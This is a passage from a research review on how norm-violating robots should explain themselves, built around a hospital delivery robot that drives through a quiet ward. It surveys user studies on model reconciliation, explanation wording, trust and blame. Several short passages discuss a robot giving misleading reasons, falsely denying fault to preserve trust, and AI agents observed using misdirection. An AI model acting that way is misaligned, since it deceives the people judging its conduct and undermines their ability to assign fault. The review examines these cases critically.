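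| Explanation | Trust in the robot (0 to 1) | Trust in the designer (0 to 1) | Chose the route without advertisements, two options | The same, three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.65 | In between | In between |
| Robot only | 0.76 | 0.71 | 56% | 35% |
| Robot and designer | 0.81 | 0.77 | 18% | 9% |

Learning that the designer wanted them to see advertisements made people trust the designer more and avoid the advertisements less. Comments suggest that many took the designer's goal for an instruction. One participant worried that choosing another route might mean "failing the brief". Caglar and colleagues also think that a few seconds of advertising was too minor to put people's interests in real conflict with the designer's. The study shows that disclosing a goal is not enough to make people guard against it, but not that people would be equally trusting about a goal that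 harmed them.

The penalty is the choice the hospital robot most needs to disclose. On the map with the drive around the grounds, the robot entered the ward because somebody set the penalty at 100, perhaps to keep deliveries fast. Caglar and colleagues let the designer change only the starting situation, so their method would need an extension to cover penalties. The robot could then say, "The hospital's settings put a fast delivery ahead of a long detour to avoid the ward." To prevent the misunderstanding seen in the study, it should add that the nurse is free to disagree and say who can change the setting.

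## Whether people understand and accept model corrections

The methods described so far depend on people accepting the facts a robot gives them and working out what follows. If the robot tells the nurse that the corridor is blocked, the lift is out of order and the courtyard has only steps, the nurse is expected to accept these facts, look for another route and find none. But the nurse might doubt the facts, or accept them without realising that they rule out every route.

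The most direct evidence comes from two studies that Chakraborti and colleagues first reported in 2018. Recent work still relies on such studies. Sarwar's thesis, for example, cites them to show that model reconciliation suits people. In both studies, a robot inside a damaged building knows which passages are blocked, while its human commander outside has an old map. The robot doesn't break a rule in either study, and its information is always right.

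### Explaining a route to a teammate

In the first study, 22 participants took the robot's place. They saw the true map with a planned route on it, next to their teammate's outdated map. For each of 12 routes, they marked corrections on the teammate's map to convince the teammate that the route worked and was the best available. Ten of the participants were also told to use as little information as possible.

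The 12 people without that instruction mostly corrected every difference between the maps, which amounts to a model patch explanation. The other ten mostly gave minimally complete explanations. Chakraborti and colleagues had expected both groups to leave out irrelevant details. They suggest that the first group didn't bother to do so because the maps differed in only a few places and nobody was short of time. If a nurse and a robot disagree about only five facts, cutting the list to two or three may likewise matter less to the nurse than the theory implies.

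Very few participants gave a plan patch explanation, which would have corrected only the teammate's mistaken beliefs about the chosen route. The participants saw that they also had to address other routes the teammate might prefer.

The study can't show that people would correct facts without prompting, because the researchers asked participants to annotate the map. Many also chose to write comments, some comparing the route with a particular alternative and others adding up costs. Most agreed that the corrections were necessary but were less confident that they were sufficient. A robot could address this by stating the conclusion as well as the facts: "Those were the only other ways to the east wing."

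### Judging a robot's route

In the second study, 27 people played the commander. On each of 12 maps, the robot proposed a route, and the participant was asked to decide whether it was the best one or just one that worked. Participants knew their map might be out of date. Before deciding, they could ask for an explanation, which appeared as corrections to their map. They could also pass.

| Event | Points |
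|---|---|
| Correct judgement | +50 |
| Wrong judgement | −20 |
| Asking for an explanation | −5 |
| Passing | 0 |
| Accepting a route the robot could not complete | −400 |

The last penalty never applied, because every route worked. The researchers announced it to discourage guessing. Participants earned $10 plus a bonus, which rose from $3 at 240 points to $10 at 540. Someone who asked for an explanation every time and judged every route correctly would score 12 × 45 = 540, enough for the top bonus. Since a correct answer was worth 70 points more than a wrong one, an explanation made up for its 5-point deduction if it raised the chance of a correct answer by at least 5/70, or about 7 percentage points.

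On six of the maps, participants always saw the robot's best route. If they asked about it, they received a randomly chosen type of explanation (model patch, minimally complete or plan patch). On the other six, the robot might instead propose the route that looked best on the participant's map, or a compromise between the two.

Chakraborti and colleagues report that participants who asked for an explanation were "overwhelmingly able" to judge the route correctly, though they give the exact shares only in a chart. The results for plan patch explanations are the most relevant to the nurse. On five maps, these explanations showed that the route worked but left open the possibility of a better one, so the researchers counted "it works" as the correct judgement. Most participants gave that answer. People can evidently tell when an explanation has not ruled out the alternatives. A nurse who hears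 only about the corridor would probably still think of the lift, although the study was about route quality, not rule-breaking.

Participants' requests for explanations did not always match the theory's predictions. When their own map showed a better route than the robot's, they should have wanted an explanation, but about 40% of the time they didn't ask for one. When the robot's route was the best on their map, they had no reason to ask, but they did about a third of the time. Sreedharan and colleagues attribute the missing requests mainly to the limits of human reasoning, since people don't always spot the better route. They think participants made unnecessary requests because the scoring encouraged caution and because checking a route took effort.

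These missing requests also affect the main result, which covers only people who asked. Sreedharan and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that someone who didn't ask may have had a different picture of the building from the one on the screen. But it leaves out many cases in which a participant should have been puzzled and made a judgement without help. A hospital robot that explains itself only after a complaint would also miss such people. A nurse who says nothing may not have noticed the lift, or may have noticed it and drawn their own conclusions.

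Most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased. They were right to trust it, because its map was accurate. The study doesn't show whether their trust would have grown just as much if the map had been wrong.

Chakraborti and colleagues also compared the robot's best routes with the routes people expected, which would need no explanation. The average route cost was 5.5 for the best routes, 8.5 for compromises and 16 for the expected routes, nearly three times that of the best. These figures depend on how the researchers drew the maps, so they are weak evidence about other buildings.

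The samples were small and young, with students in the first study and people aged 19 to 31 in the second. Some of the published counts are also inconsistent. The paper gives the number of maps on which a plan patch explanation is insufficient as four in one place and five in another. The reported numbers of cases add up to 447, but 27 people judging 12 maps each would produce only 324. The broad pattern is probably sound, but the percentages are approximate.

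### Choosing words the listener knows

In the search-and-rescue studies, corrections were marks on a map, so nobody had to understand technical terms. A robot that speaks has to choose its words, and the formal definitions don't cover wording. The definitions also treat corrections as interchangeable if they have the same logical effect. *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types* (2019) tested that assumption and found that people preferred corrections about the effects of actions.

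*PLEASE* (Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2023) presents a way to remove unfamiliar terms from an explanation. Suppose the robot's data contains the statements "the lift has fault E14" and "a lift with fault E14 does not work", but the nurse has never heard of fault E14. The program combines the statements into "the lift does not work" and discards the originals.

In general, if K is a set of statements and t is the term to remove, the new set is

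F(K, t) = K↓t ∪ Res(K↑t, t).

K↓t contains the statements that don't mention t, and K↑t contains those that do. Res(K↑t, t) contains every conclusion the program can draw by using t to link two statements. Any conclusion that followed from the old set and doesn't mention t still follows from the new one, so the explanation remains valid.

If the program removed too many terms, the robot would say that it had to enter the ward because it had to enter the ward. The program therefore removes only as many terms as it must to find an explanation within a set length, and it never removes terms the listener knows.

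Vasileiou and Yeoh tested the idea on 120 people recruited online. Participants sent an imaginary robot to a location on a grid. The robot also transmitted some data, and participants asked it why. The researchers had replaced some words in the explanation with Greek letters and told participants what one, two or three of the letters meant. Half received a fitted explanation, which used only letters they knew, and the other half received the standard version. Each table cell gives the average rating out of 5 for the fitted explanation, then for the standard one.

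| Statement | One letter known | Two letters known | Three letters known |
|---|---|---|---|
| It helped me understand the robot's decision | 3.90, 2.65 | 4.45, 2.60 | 3.60, 2.70 |
| It is complete | 3.75, 2.60 | 3.95, 2.80 | 3.15, 2.80 |
| I could explain the behaviour to someone else | 3.95, 2.10 | 4.05, 2.30 | 3.35, 2.75 |

With one or two known letters, the fitted explanation scored significantly higher on all seven questionnaire statements. With three known letters, it scored significantly higher on only three statements, and the differences in the last two rows of the table were not significant. This is roughly as expected, since people who know more of the terms have less need for a fitted explanation.

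The comparison is a weak test, because few people would like an explanation full of undefined Greek letters. The researchers also asked participants whether they understood the explanations but did not test their understanding. Participants found the explanation more complete when the program had removed terms from it. A nurse who feels that the robot has told them everything may therefore be reacting to clear wording, and the robot may still have left out a route.

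### The reasons people give themselves

To find out what explanations suit people, Krarup and colleagues had 20 people write their own. The written questionnaire covered four planning tasks, each with its best plan and two questions about why an added restriction made the plan worse or the task impossible, for 160 answers in total.

One of the questions about impossibility resembles the nurse's. A driver has to deliver meat to a butcher, and the meat spoils after 21 minutes outside a refrigerator. The large truck has no refrigerator and is too heavy for the bridge, and the other route takes 25 minutes. When asked why the delivery becomes impossible with this truck, 16 of the 20 participants mentioned its weight. Krarup and colleagues class this as a partial explanation, because without the weight limit the truck would still be slower than a refrigerated one. The partial explanation would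 be enough for someone who, like the nurse, wants to know only whether the delivery was possible.

Of the 160 answers, 123 gave a cause and 37 only described how the plans differed. "The lift was out of order" would count as a cause, and "I went through the ward instead of taking the lift" as a description. This gives some support to explanations that name the cause.

The researchers also matched 151 of the answers (94%) to restrictions that a program could drop from the task. This is limited evidence, because they could treat almost any reason a participant mentioned as a restriction to drop. The effect of dropping the restrictions is more informative. Of the 265 restrictions extracted from the answers, dropping 159 removed the whole difference between the plans, while dropping 48 had no effect. In the satellite task, for example, participants blamed the time needed to switch on and calibrate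 a second instrument, although the satellite could do this while busy with something else. People's explanations are therefore a good guide to the kind of reason a robot should give, but a program still has to check that the reason is true.

Krarup and colleagues had expected people to give a single cause, but only 71 of the 151 answers contained just one. The rest contained two to five. As in the first search-and-rescue study, people did not make their explanations as short as possible when nobody had asked them to.

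All 20 participants had a full and accurate description of each task. They were explaining a puzzle and had no listener with mistaken beliefs to correct.

### Templates or conversation

Even a well-chosen explanation may leave the nurse with further questions. The 2026 paper *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* reports an experiment on ways to let people ask them. The 131 participants planned a family's afternoon, choosing from 19 goals, such as cooking dinner and taking the children to a match. The goals conflicted in 224 ways. Each goal was worth points, and participants had 15 minutes to find a combination that scored as high as possible. The highest possible score was 27.

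When participants asked why a goal was impossible or how to achieve it, the same program computed the answers for both groups. One group chose questions from a menu and received answers in fixed wording. The other could type questions freely or pick from suggestions, and a language model translated their questions for the program and its answers for them.

| | Fixed templates | Language model |
|---|---|---|
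| Participants | 65 | 66 |
| Average best score | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Reached the maximum | 9 | 10 |
| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The difference in scores was not statistically significant, but participants rated the language model significantly higher for helping them improve their plans and for making the task easier. In the language model group, people who asked more questions also tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), but the other group showed no such pattern. This may mean that conversation helps those who use it, or that more capable and motivated people ask more questions.

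The system had suggested about 62% of the questions in the language-model group. In a pilot study, people had often struggled to think of questions. A hospital robot could therefore suggest questions to the nurse, such as "Why not the lift?" and "Was there any way to avoid the ward?"

In a manual check of 100 questions, the language model had interpreted 91 correctly. The researchers did not check whether its summaries of the answers were accurate. That check would be essential in a dispute about a violation, because a small change in wording can turn "I found no other route" into "there was no other route".

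### What these measurements miss

Of the four studies in which people received or gave explanations, only the search-and-rescue study involved an outdated picture of the situation. The results show that people can recognise a good route from corrections and that they like explanations they can read and question. The system's own facts were accurate in all four studies, so we don't know from them whether people can tell a true correction from a false one.

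Trust ratings cannot fill this gap. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues had people decide whether to send a delivery robot out by itself or control it manually while they worked on something else. After a failure, long explanations were most effective at repairing trust, while denial was most effective at preventing its loss. A robot that wrongly denies fault could therefore score well on a trust questionnaire. Higher trust did not come with greater caution in the study of designers' goals, and the unsolvability study measured only preferences.

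The system of Besch and colleagues, which accepts corrections, still awaits a test with users.

### A test with a robot that can be wrong

A study using the hospital map could fill this gap. Participants would play the nurse and start with the nurse's five beliefs, so they would all believe that the robot could avoid the ward by taking the corridor or the lift. In every case, the corridor would be blocked, the courtyard would have steps, and the robot would believe that the lift was out of order.

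The robot would be right for half of the participants, who would have read in yesterday's notice that the lift was working, although it has since broken down. It would be wrong for the other half, who would have watched a recording of someone riding in the lift five minutes before the delivery. Each participant would judge only one delivery, because catching the robot in a mistake would make them more suspicious the next time.

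The study could proceed as follows:

1. Participants mark every route that they think avoids the ward. This confirms that they hold the intended beliefs.
2. They watch the robot go through the ward and say whether it could have avoided doing so.
3. They receive one of four explanations, chosen at random.
4. They can pay 5 points to check one of the robot's facts.
5. They give their verdict again, for 50 points if it is correct and −20 if it is wrong.
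6. A porter mentions that the courtyard gate is open, and they give a final verdict on the same terms.

Everyone would give a verdict before and after the explanation, so the results would include people who would never have asked for one. The theory makes a definite prediction about participants who believe whatever they are told:

| Explanation | Verdict after the explanation | Verdict after the porter's remark |
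|---|---|---|
| The storeroom light is off | Avoidable | Avoidable |
| Corridor blocked | Avoidable | Avoidable |
| Corridor blocked, lift out of order | Unavoidable | Avoidable |
| Corridor blocked, lift out of order, courtyard has only steps | Unavoidable | Unavoidable |

The storeroom light would show whether people accept an explanation just because the robot gave one. The last two rows compare a minimally complete explanation with a minimally monotonic one, which the search-and-rescue game did not include.

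If the robot is right about the lift, the correct verdict is "unavoidable" throughout. If it is wrong, the correct verdict is "avoidable", and a participant who believes the full explanation will get it wrong. The main measure should therefore be

the share who say "avoidable" when it was − the share who say "avoidable" when it wasn't.

Suppose one explanation convinces everyone that the robot had no choice, whether or not that is true. It would score 100% in a study where the robot is always right, but 0 on this measure. Suppose that with another explanation, 80% of people say the violation was avoidable when it was, and 10% say so when it wasn't. It would score 70 percentage points on this measure, although it would do slightly worse than the first in a study where the robot is always right.

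The study would have to be much larger than the earlier ones. Detecting a difference between 80% and 65% correct verdicts takes about 135 people per group, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Testing four explanations with the lift in each of two states requires eight groups, or about 1,080 people. Some participants should be hospital staff, who know how often lifts break down and how reliable the notices are.

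A second version could remove the norm and make the ward route merely slow, so that the question becomes whether the robot could have taken a quicker route. If the same explanations succeeded and failed in both versions, designers would have better reason to apply the research on plan cost to norm violations.

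## How people judge a robot's reasons for breaking a norm

Suppose the nurse accepts that the corridor is blocked, the lift is out of order and the courtyard has only steps. They then agree that the robot had to enter the quiet ward to deliver the medicine, but they may still think it should have stayed out.

### From a broken norm to blame

In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) separate judgements about acts from judgements about agents. "Driving through the ward was wrong" is about an act, and someone can hold that view just by pointing to the norm. "The robot is to blame" is about an agent, and people expect whoever says it to have grounds. According to their theory, an observer arrives at blame through a series of questions:

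1. Did something violate a norm?
2. Did an agent cause it?
3. Did the agent do so intentionally?
4. If it was intentional, what were the agent's reasons? The better they justify the act, the less blame there is.
5. If it was unintentional, should the agent have prevented it, and could it have?

The hospital robot planned its route into the ward, so the nurse will ask about its reasons. Only question 5 mentions avoidability, but avoidability also matters here, because the delivery is a good reason for entering the ward only if the robot had no other way to make the delivery.

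One trip can also raise both kinds of question. If the robot intentionally enters the ward and its motor unintentionally wakes a patient, the nurse could blame the robot for either.

| What the nurse asks | What correcting facts about the building can do |
|---|---|
| Did the robot break a norm and cause this itself? | Nothing, because the nurse saw it drive in |
| Did it mean to enter the ward? | Reveal that it did, if the nurse thought it was lost |
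| Were its reasons good enough? | Show that no other route was open, but not that the delivery justified breaking the norm |
| Should it have avoided waking the patient? | Very little, because this depends on what the robot owes to patients |
| Could it have avoided waking the patient? | Show that no route around the ward was open |

In the second row, a nurse who thought the robot had taken a wrong turn would learn from the explanation that it chose the ward. Malle and colleagues hold that people respond strongly to intentional violations, so on their theory an accurate explanation could lead the nurse to blame the robot more if its reasons seem poor.

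The theory also suggests why correcting a fact can reduce blame. "You could have taken the lift" is the nurse's evidence against the robot. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later account of the same theory, argues that communities demand such evidence because blame can harm the critic, the accused and everyone around them. If the lift was broken, the nurse has to find other grounds for blaming the robot or stop blaming it.

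### Why "I had no other route" may not be enough

In the experiments in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, most people thought that someone still had an obligation when they could not fulfil it, even in life-or-death situations. Blame did depend on ability, although the paper presents this as an initial test. If people judge robots in the same way, the robot should tell the nurse that the quiet-ward norm applied but that the robot could not keep it.

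However, the robot could have stayed at the pharmacy. If the nurse disputes the goal by saying that the medicine could have waited, the robot cannot answer that objection with facts about the lift or the corridor.

In *A Robot's Justifications, but not Explanations, Mitigate People's Moral Criticism and Preserve Their Trust*, Malle and Phillips (2023) tested which answers reduce blame and preserve trust when a robot has been instructed to act in a moral dilemma, where acting and not acting may both violate a norm. *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the result: robots attracted less blame and kept people's trust when they justified themselves by appealing to normative principles, but not when they gave correct explanations that were only causal. In a 2025 talk, *Could Generative Language Models Have Moral Trustworthiness?*,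 Malle adds that justifications affect people's trust even when there is moral disagreement.

"The lift was out of order" is a causal explanation, so it may need "and the patient needed the medicine" to go with it. That doesn't make the fact about the lift dispensable. A true dilemma has no violation-free option, so in these experiments there was none for a causal explanation to rule out. The nurse believes there are two. Applying the theory of Malle and colleagues to the hospital gives these predictions, for a nurse who believes what the robot says:

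| What the robot says | Could it have delivered without entering the ward? | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | High |
| "The patient needed the medicine" | Yes, by the corridor or the lift | High |
| The corridor, the lift and the steps | No | Depends on how urgent the nurse thinks the delivery was |
| Both | No | Low |

The justification fails by itself because the nurse thinks the lift would have served the patient just as well.

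The robot's explanation may also be dishonest. In the original hospital example, delivery is a fixed goal, so the robot would have driven through the ward just as readily to deliver a magazine. If it said that it entered because the patient needed the medicine, it would be citing a true consideration that played no part in its choice. Taraz and colleagues observed this kind of misdirection in AI agents keeping information confidential.

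A designer can make the statement true by letting the robot weigh the delivery against the norm. Suppose the penalty is 500 for leaving a painkiller undelivered and 20 for leaving a magazine undelivered. The route through the ward totals 104, so the robot enters the ward for the painkiller but leaves the magazine at the pharmacy. The patient's need then explains the choice. If the designer instead keeps the goal fixed, the robot can attribute the judgement to the people who made it: "The hospital treats every delivery of medicine as essential."

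### Choosing between a moral reason and a practical one

Hanson and colleagues asked which reasons people want from a robot that has a moral objection and a practical difficulty at the same time. In their videos, a small humanoid robot stood between two people, one of them asleep. The other told it to push, drop or throw a cup onto the sleeper. The cup was empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. The robot always refused, and participants saw four versions of the refusal:

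- It gave no reason.
- It said that the act would be wrong, for example because it would cause harm.
- It gave the chance that it would fail if it tried, which was 10% for pushing, 50% for dropping and 100% for throwing.
- It gave both reasons.

Each of the 97 participants judged three of the nine requests and chose the refusal they preferred, making 291 choices in all.

| Preferred refusal | Push | Drop | Throw | Total |
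|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral reason only | 47 | 40 | 45 | 132 |
| Both reasons | 37 | 47 | 42 | 126 |
| Practical reason only | 5 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| No reason | 8 | 7 | 5 | 20 |

People preferred a refusal that included the moral reason in 89% of choices, and one that included the practical reason in 48%. Neither the seriousness of the wrong nor the difficulty of the task made a real difference. Even when the robot was certain to fail, only 5 of 97 choices were for the practical reason alone.

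Some participants thought the practical reason weakened the moral one. One wrote of the robot, "Its ability to throw things should not be the decisive factor". Others wanted the full reasoning so that people could oversee the robot, or pointed out that it has a practical use, since someone who knows that the robot throws badly won't ask it to throw something away. The nurse could likewise benefit from hearing that the lift is out of order, particularly if they are about to move a patient.

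Hanson and colleagues also point out that either reason can mislead if the robot gives it alone. "I can't throw accurately" suggests that the robot would throw the coffee if it could, while "It would be wrong" suggests that it can. Similarly, if the hospital robot mentions only the closed routes, it may seem to regard the quiet ward as just another corridor, and if it mentions only the patient's need, it may seem to concede that the lift was running.

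This study is weaker evidence about the nurse than it appears from the totals. It concerns refusals, where the robot keeps the norm. The robot ought to refuse anyway, so people can reasonably call its inability, a second reason to refuse, irrelevant. In the ward, the robot broke the norm because it was unable to follow it, so leaving out the inability would remove most of the defence.

The participants also knew in advance what the robot could do, because their instructions described pushing as somewhat challenging for it and throwing as nearly impossible. Hanson and colleagues acknowledge that the practical reasons might therefore not have served as "model reconciliation devices", since people were judging explanations they did not necessarily need. The nurse, however, does need to hear about the lift. If participants had believed that the robot could throw well, more of them might have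 wanted to hear that it could not.

The study recorded which refusal people liked and did not measure blame. Most participants also considered the requests clearly wrong. The average wrongness rating was 4.7 out of 7 even with an empty cup, and 6.5 with hot coffee. Hanson and colleagues suggest testing milder violations and norms that fewer people accept, which would make the test cases more like a rule about quiet.

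### What the shopping dialogues showed

Kasenberg and colleagues evaluated the robot that shopped for glasses and a watch, whose answers refer directly to its norms. In this part of their 2019 work on justifications, 89 people each read five short dialogues in one of three versions:

- In the full version, the robot explained in ordinary English what else it could have done, which rules that would have broken and why that would have been worse.
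- In the literal version, the content was the same but the rules appeared in a stilted translation from logic, such as "always not leave the store and holding the glasses and not bought the glasses".
- In the short version, the researchers wrote the answers by hand. These gave only a verdict, such as "The alternative would have broken more important rules."

Participants rated their agreement with three statements on a five-point scale.

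| Statement | Variation in ratings explained by the version | Full compared with literal | Full compared with short |
|---|---|---|---|
| I understand what the robot is trying to communicate | 25% | Higher | Higher |
| I understand how the robot makes decisions | 28% | Higher | Higher |
| I trust this robot's ability to obey norms in a principled way | 12% | Higher | No significant difference (p = 0.06) |

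The comparison with the literal version tests only wording, not the quality of the reasons. It shows that people prefer good English to transcribed logic.

The short version is more relevant to justification because it refers to "more important rules" without naming them. Naming the rules made the robot's decisions seem easier to understand. It is unclear whether this also increased trust, because that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The short answers also lacked the follow-up questions of the full dialogues, so some of the gap could be due to their brevity.

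None of the three statements was about blame, and the readers had no reason to doubt the robot's account of the shop. One of the five dialogues included the answer that buying everything was impossible, but Kasenberg and colleagues reported the ratings for all five dialogues together, so we cannot tell how people received that answer. No reader in the study was in the nurse's position, which would have meant believing that the robot had enough money for both items.

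### Whether people judge robots as they judge each other

A theory of how people blame people may not fit robots. In his talk, Malle reports that about 70% of people consider robots and AI viable targets of blame. The rest would presumably blame the hospital, the designers or nobody. Malle also reports that people explain a robot's behaviour by its reasons, as they do a human's, but prefer reasons based on beliefs to those based on desires. This is encouraging for model reconciliation, since "it thought the lift was out of order" is a reason based on a belief.

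People also seem to expect robots to act when sacrificing one person would save several. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) compared how people judge robots and humans in this situation, in two experiments with 316 participants in total. Participants expected the robot to make the sacrifice more than they expected a human to, and blamed the robot more if it did not. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) found that people in both Japan and the United States also blamed robots more than humans for failing to intervene.

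If this also holds when less is at stake, people might blame a robot more than a person for leaving a patient without medicine to keep a ward quiet. But lives were at stake in these dilemmas, and nobody would expect a robot to break a norm to deliver a magazine.

People also don't always want robots to maximize benefit regardless of norms. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, on rescues where doing nothing was not an option. People judged a robot more favourably for saving one innocent victim than for saving two people who had caused the accident. So "the total benefit was greater" may not satisfy the nurse as an explanation from the hospital robot. A patient's need for medicine is a more specific reason, which most hospital staff already accept.

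The robot's wording may also matter. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* found that people held a robot more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones when a story described its actions in mental terms, and more responsible for good consequences when it did not. The researchers suggest that people fall back on charitable explanations when nothing in the story mentions a culpable state of mind. They had also reworded the question about responsibility, so the mental terms may not account for the whole reversal. Still, a nurse might react differently to "I decided to go through the ward" than to "my route went through the ward". The vaguer wording might reduce blame, but it would also obscure that the robot chose the route.

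### When the nurse has already made up their mind

In the theory of Malle and colleagues, people move from questions about facts to a judgment of blame, but blame may also influence how they see the facts. Spellman replied in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals* that blame may be part of a back-and-forth process that draws on causal reasoning and on thoughts about what could have happened instead. The review *Moral judgment as information processing* describes related theories in which a bad event leads people to see the agent's part in it as more culpable. A nurse angry about a woken patient might think of more routes the robot could have taken and doubt what it says about the lift.

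This would be a problem for any explanation given after the violation. *Moral judgements of fairness-related actions are flexibly updated* lists several biases that could keep people from changing their first judgement, including anchoring, where people adjust too little from their starting point, and a tendency to pay less attention to information that doesn't fit. Yet participants did revise their judgements when they learned more. The research was about fairness, not robots or broken rules, but it gives some reason to think that a late explanation is better than none. A robot that explains itself before entering the ward avoids the problem, because the nurse has nothing to blame it for yet.

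The nurse may be right. Suppose the lift was running and the robot's information was out of date. The robot entered the ward intentionally, and its reasons were good given what it believed. But it did not intend to rely on false information, so the nurse can ask the questions people ask about accidents: could the robot have found out that the lift was running, and should it have?

How much a robot can be blamed for acting on a false belief depends on how sure it was. A nurse has much better grounds for blaming a robot that was only 70% sure the lift was broken, and so should have checked, than one that was 99% sure. If staff repaired the lift but never updated the robot's data, some of the blame may belong to them.

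Recent experiments have examined related situations, including refusals (*When Robots Say No*, 2025) and failed deliveries (Mangalindan and colleagues). In the delivery study, people whose trust was high kept it after a failure 88% of the time if the robot denied making a mistake and 83% if it gave a long explanation. Among people whose trust was already low, a long explanation restored it 10% of the time and a denial never did.

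Mangalindan and colleagues think denial succeeded because it shifted the blame onto something else, and they consider it inappropriate when the robot is at fault. The explanation "The lift was out of order" also shifts the blame, and the nurse should accept it if the lift was broken. If the robot has since learned that the lift was running, repeating the explanation would be a false denial. Denial's benefit over a long explanation in that study was only 5 percentage points.
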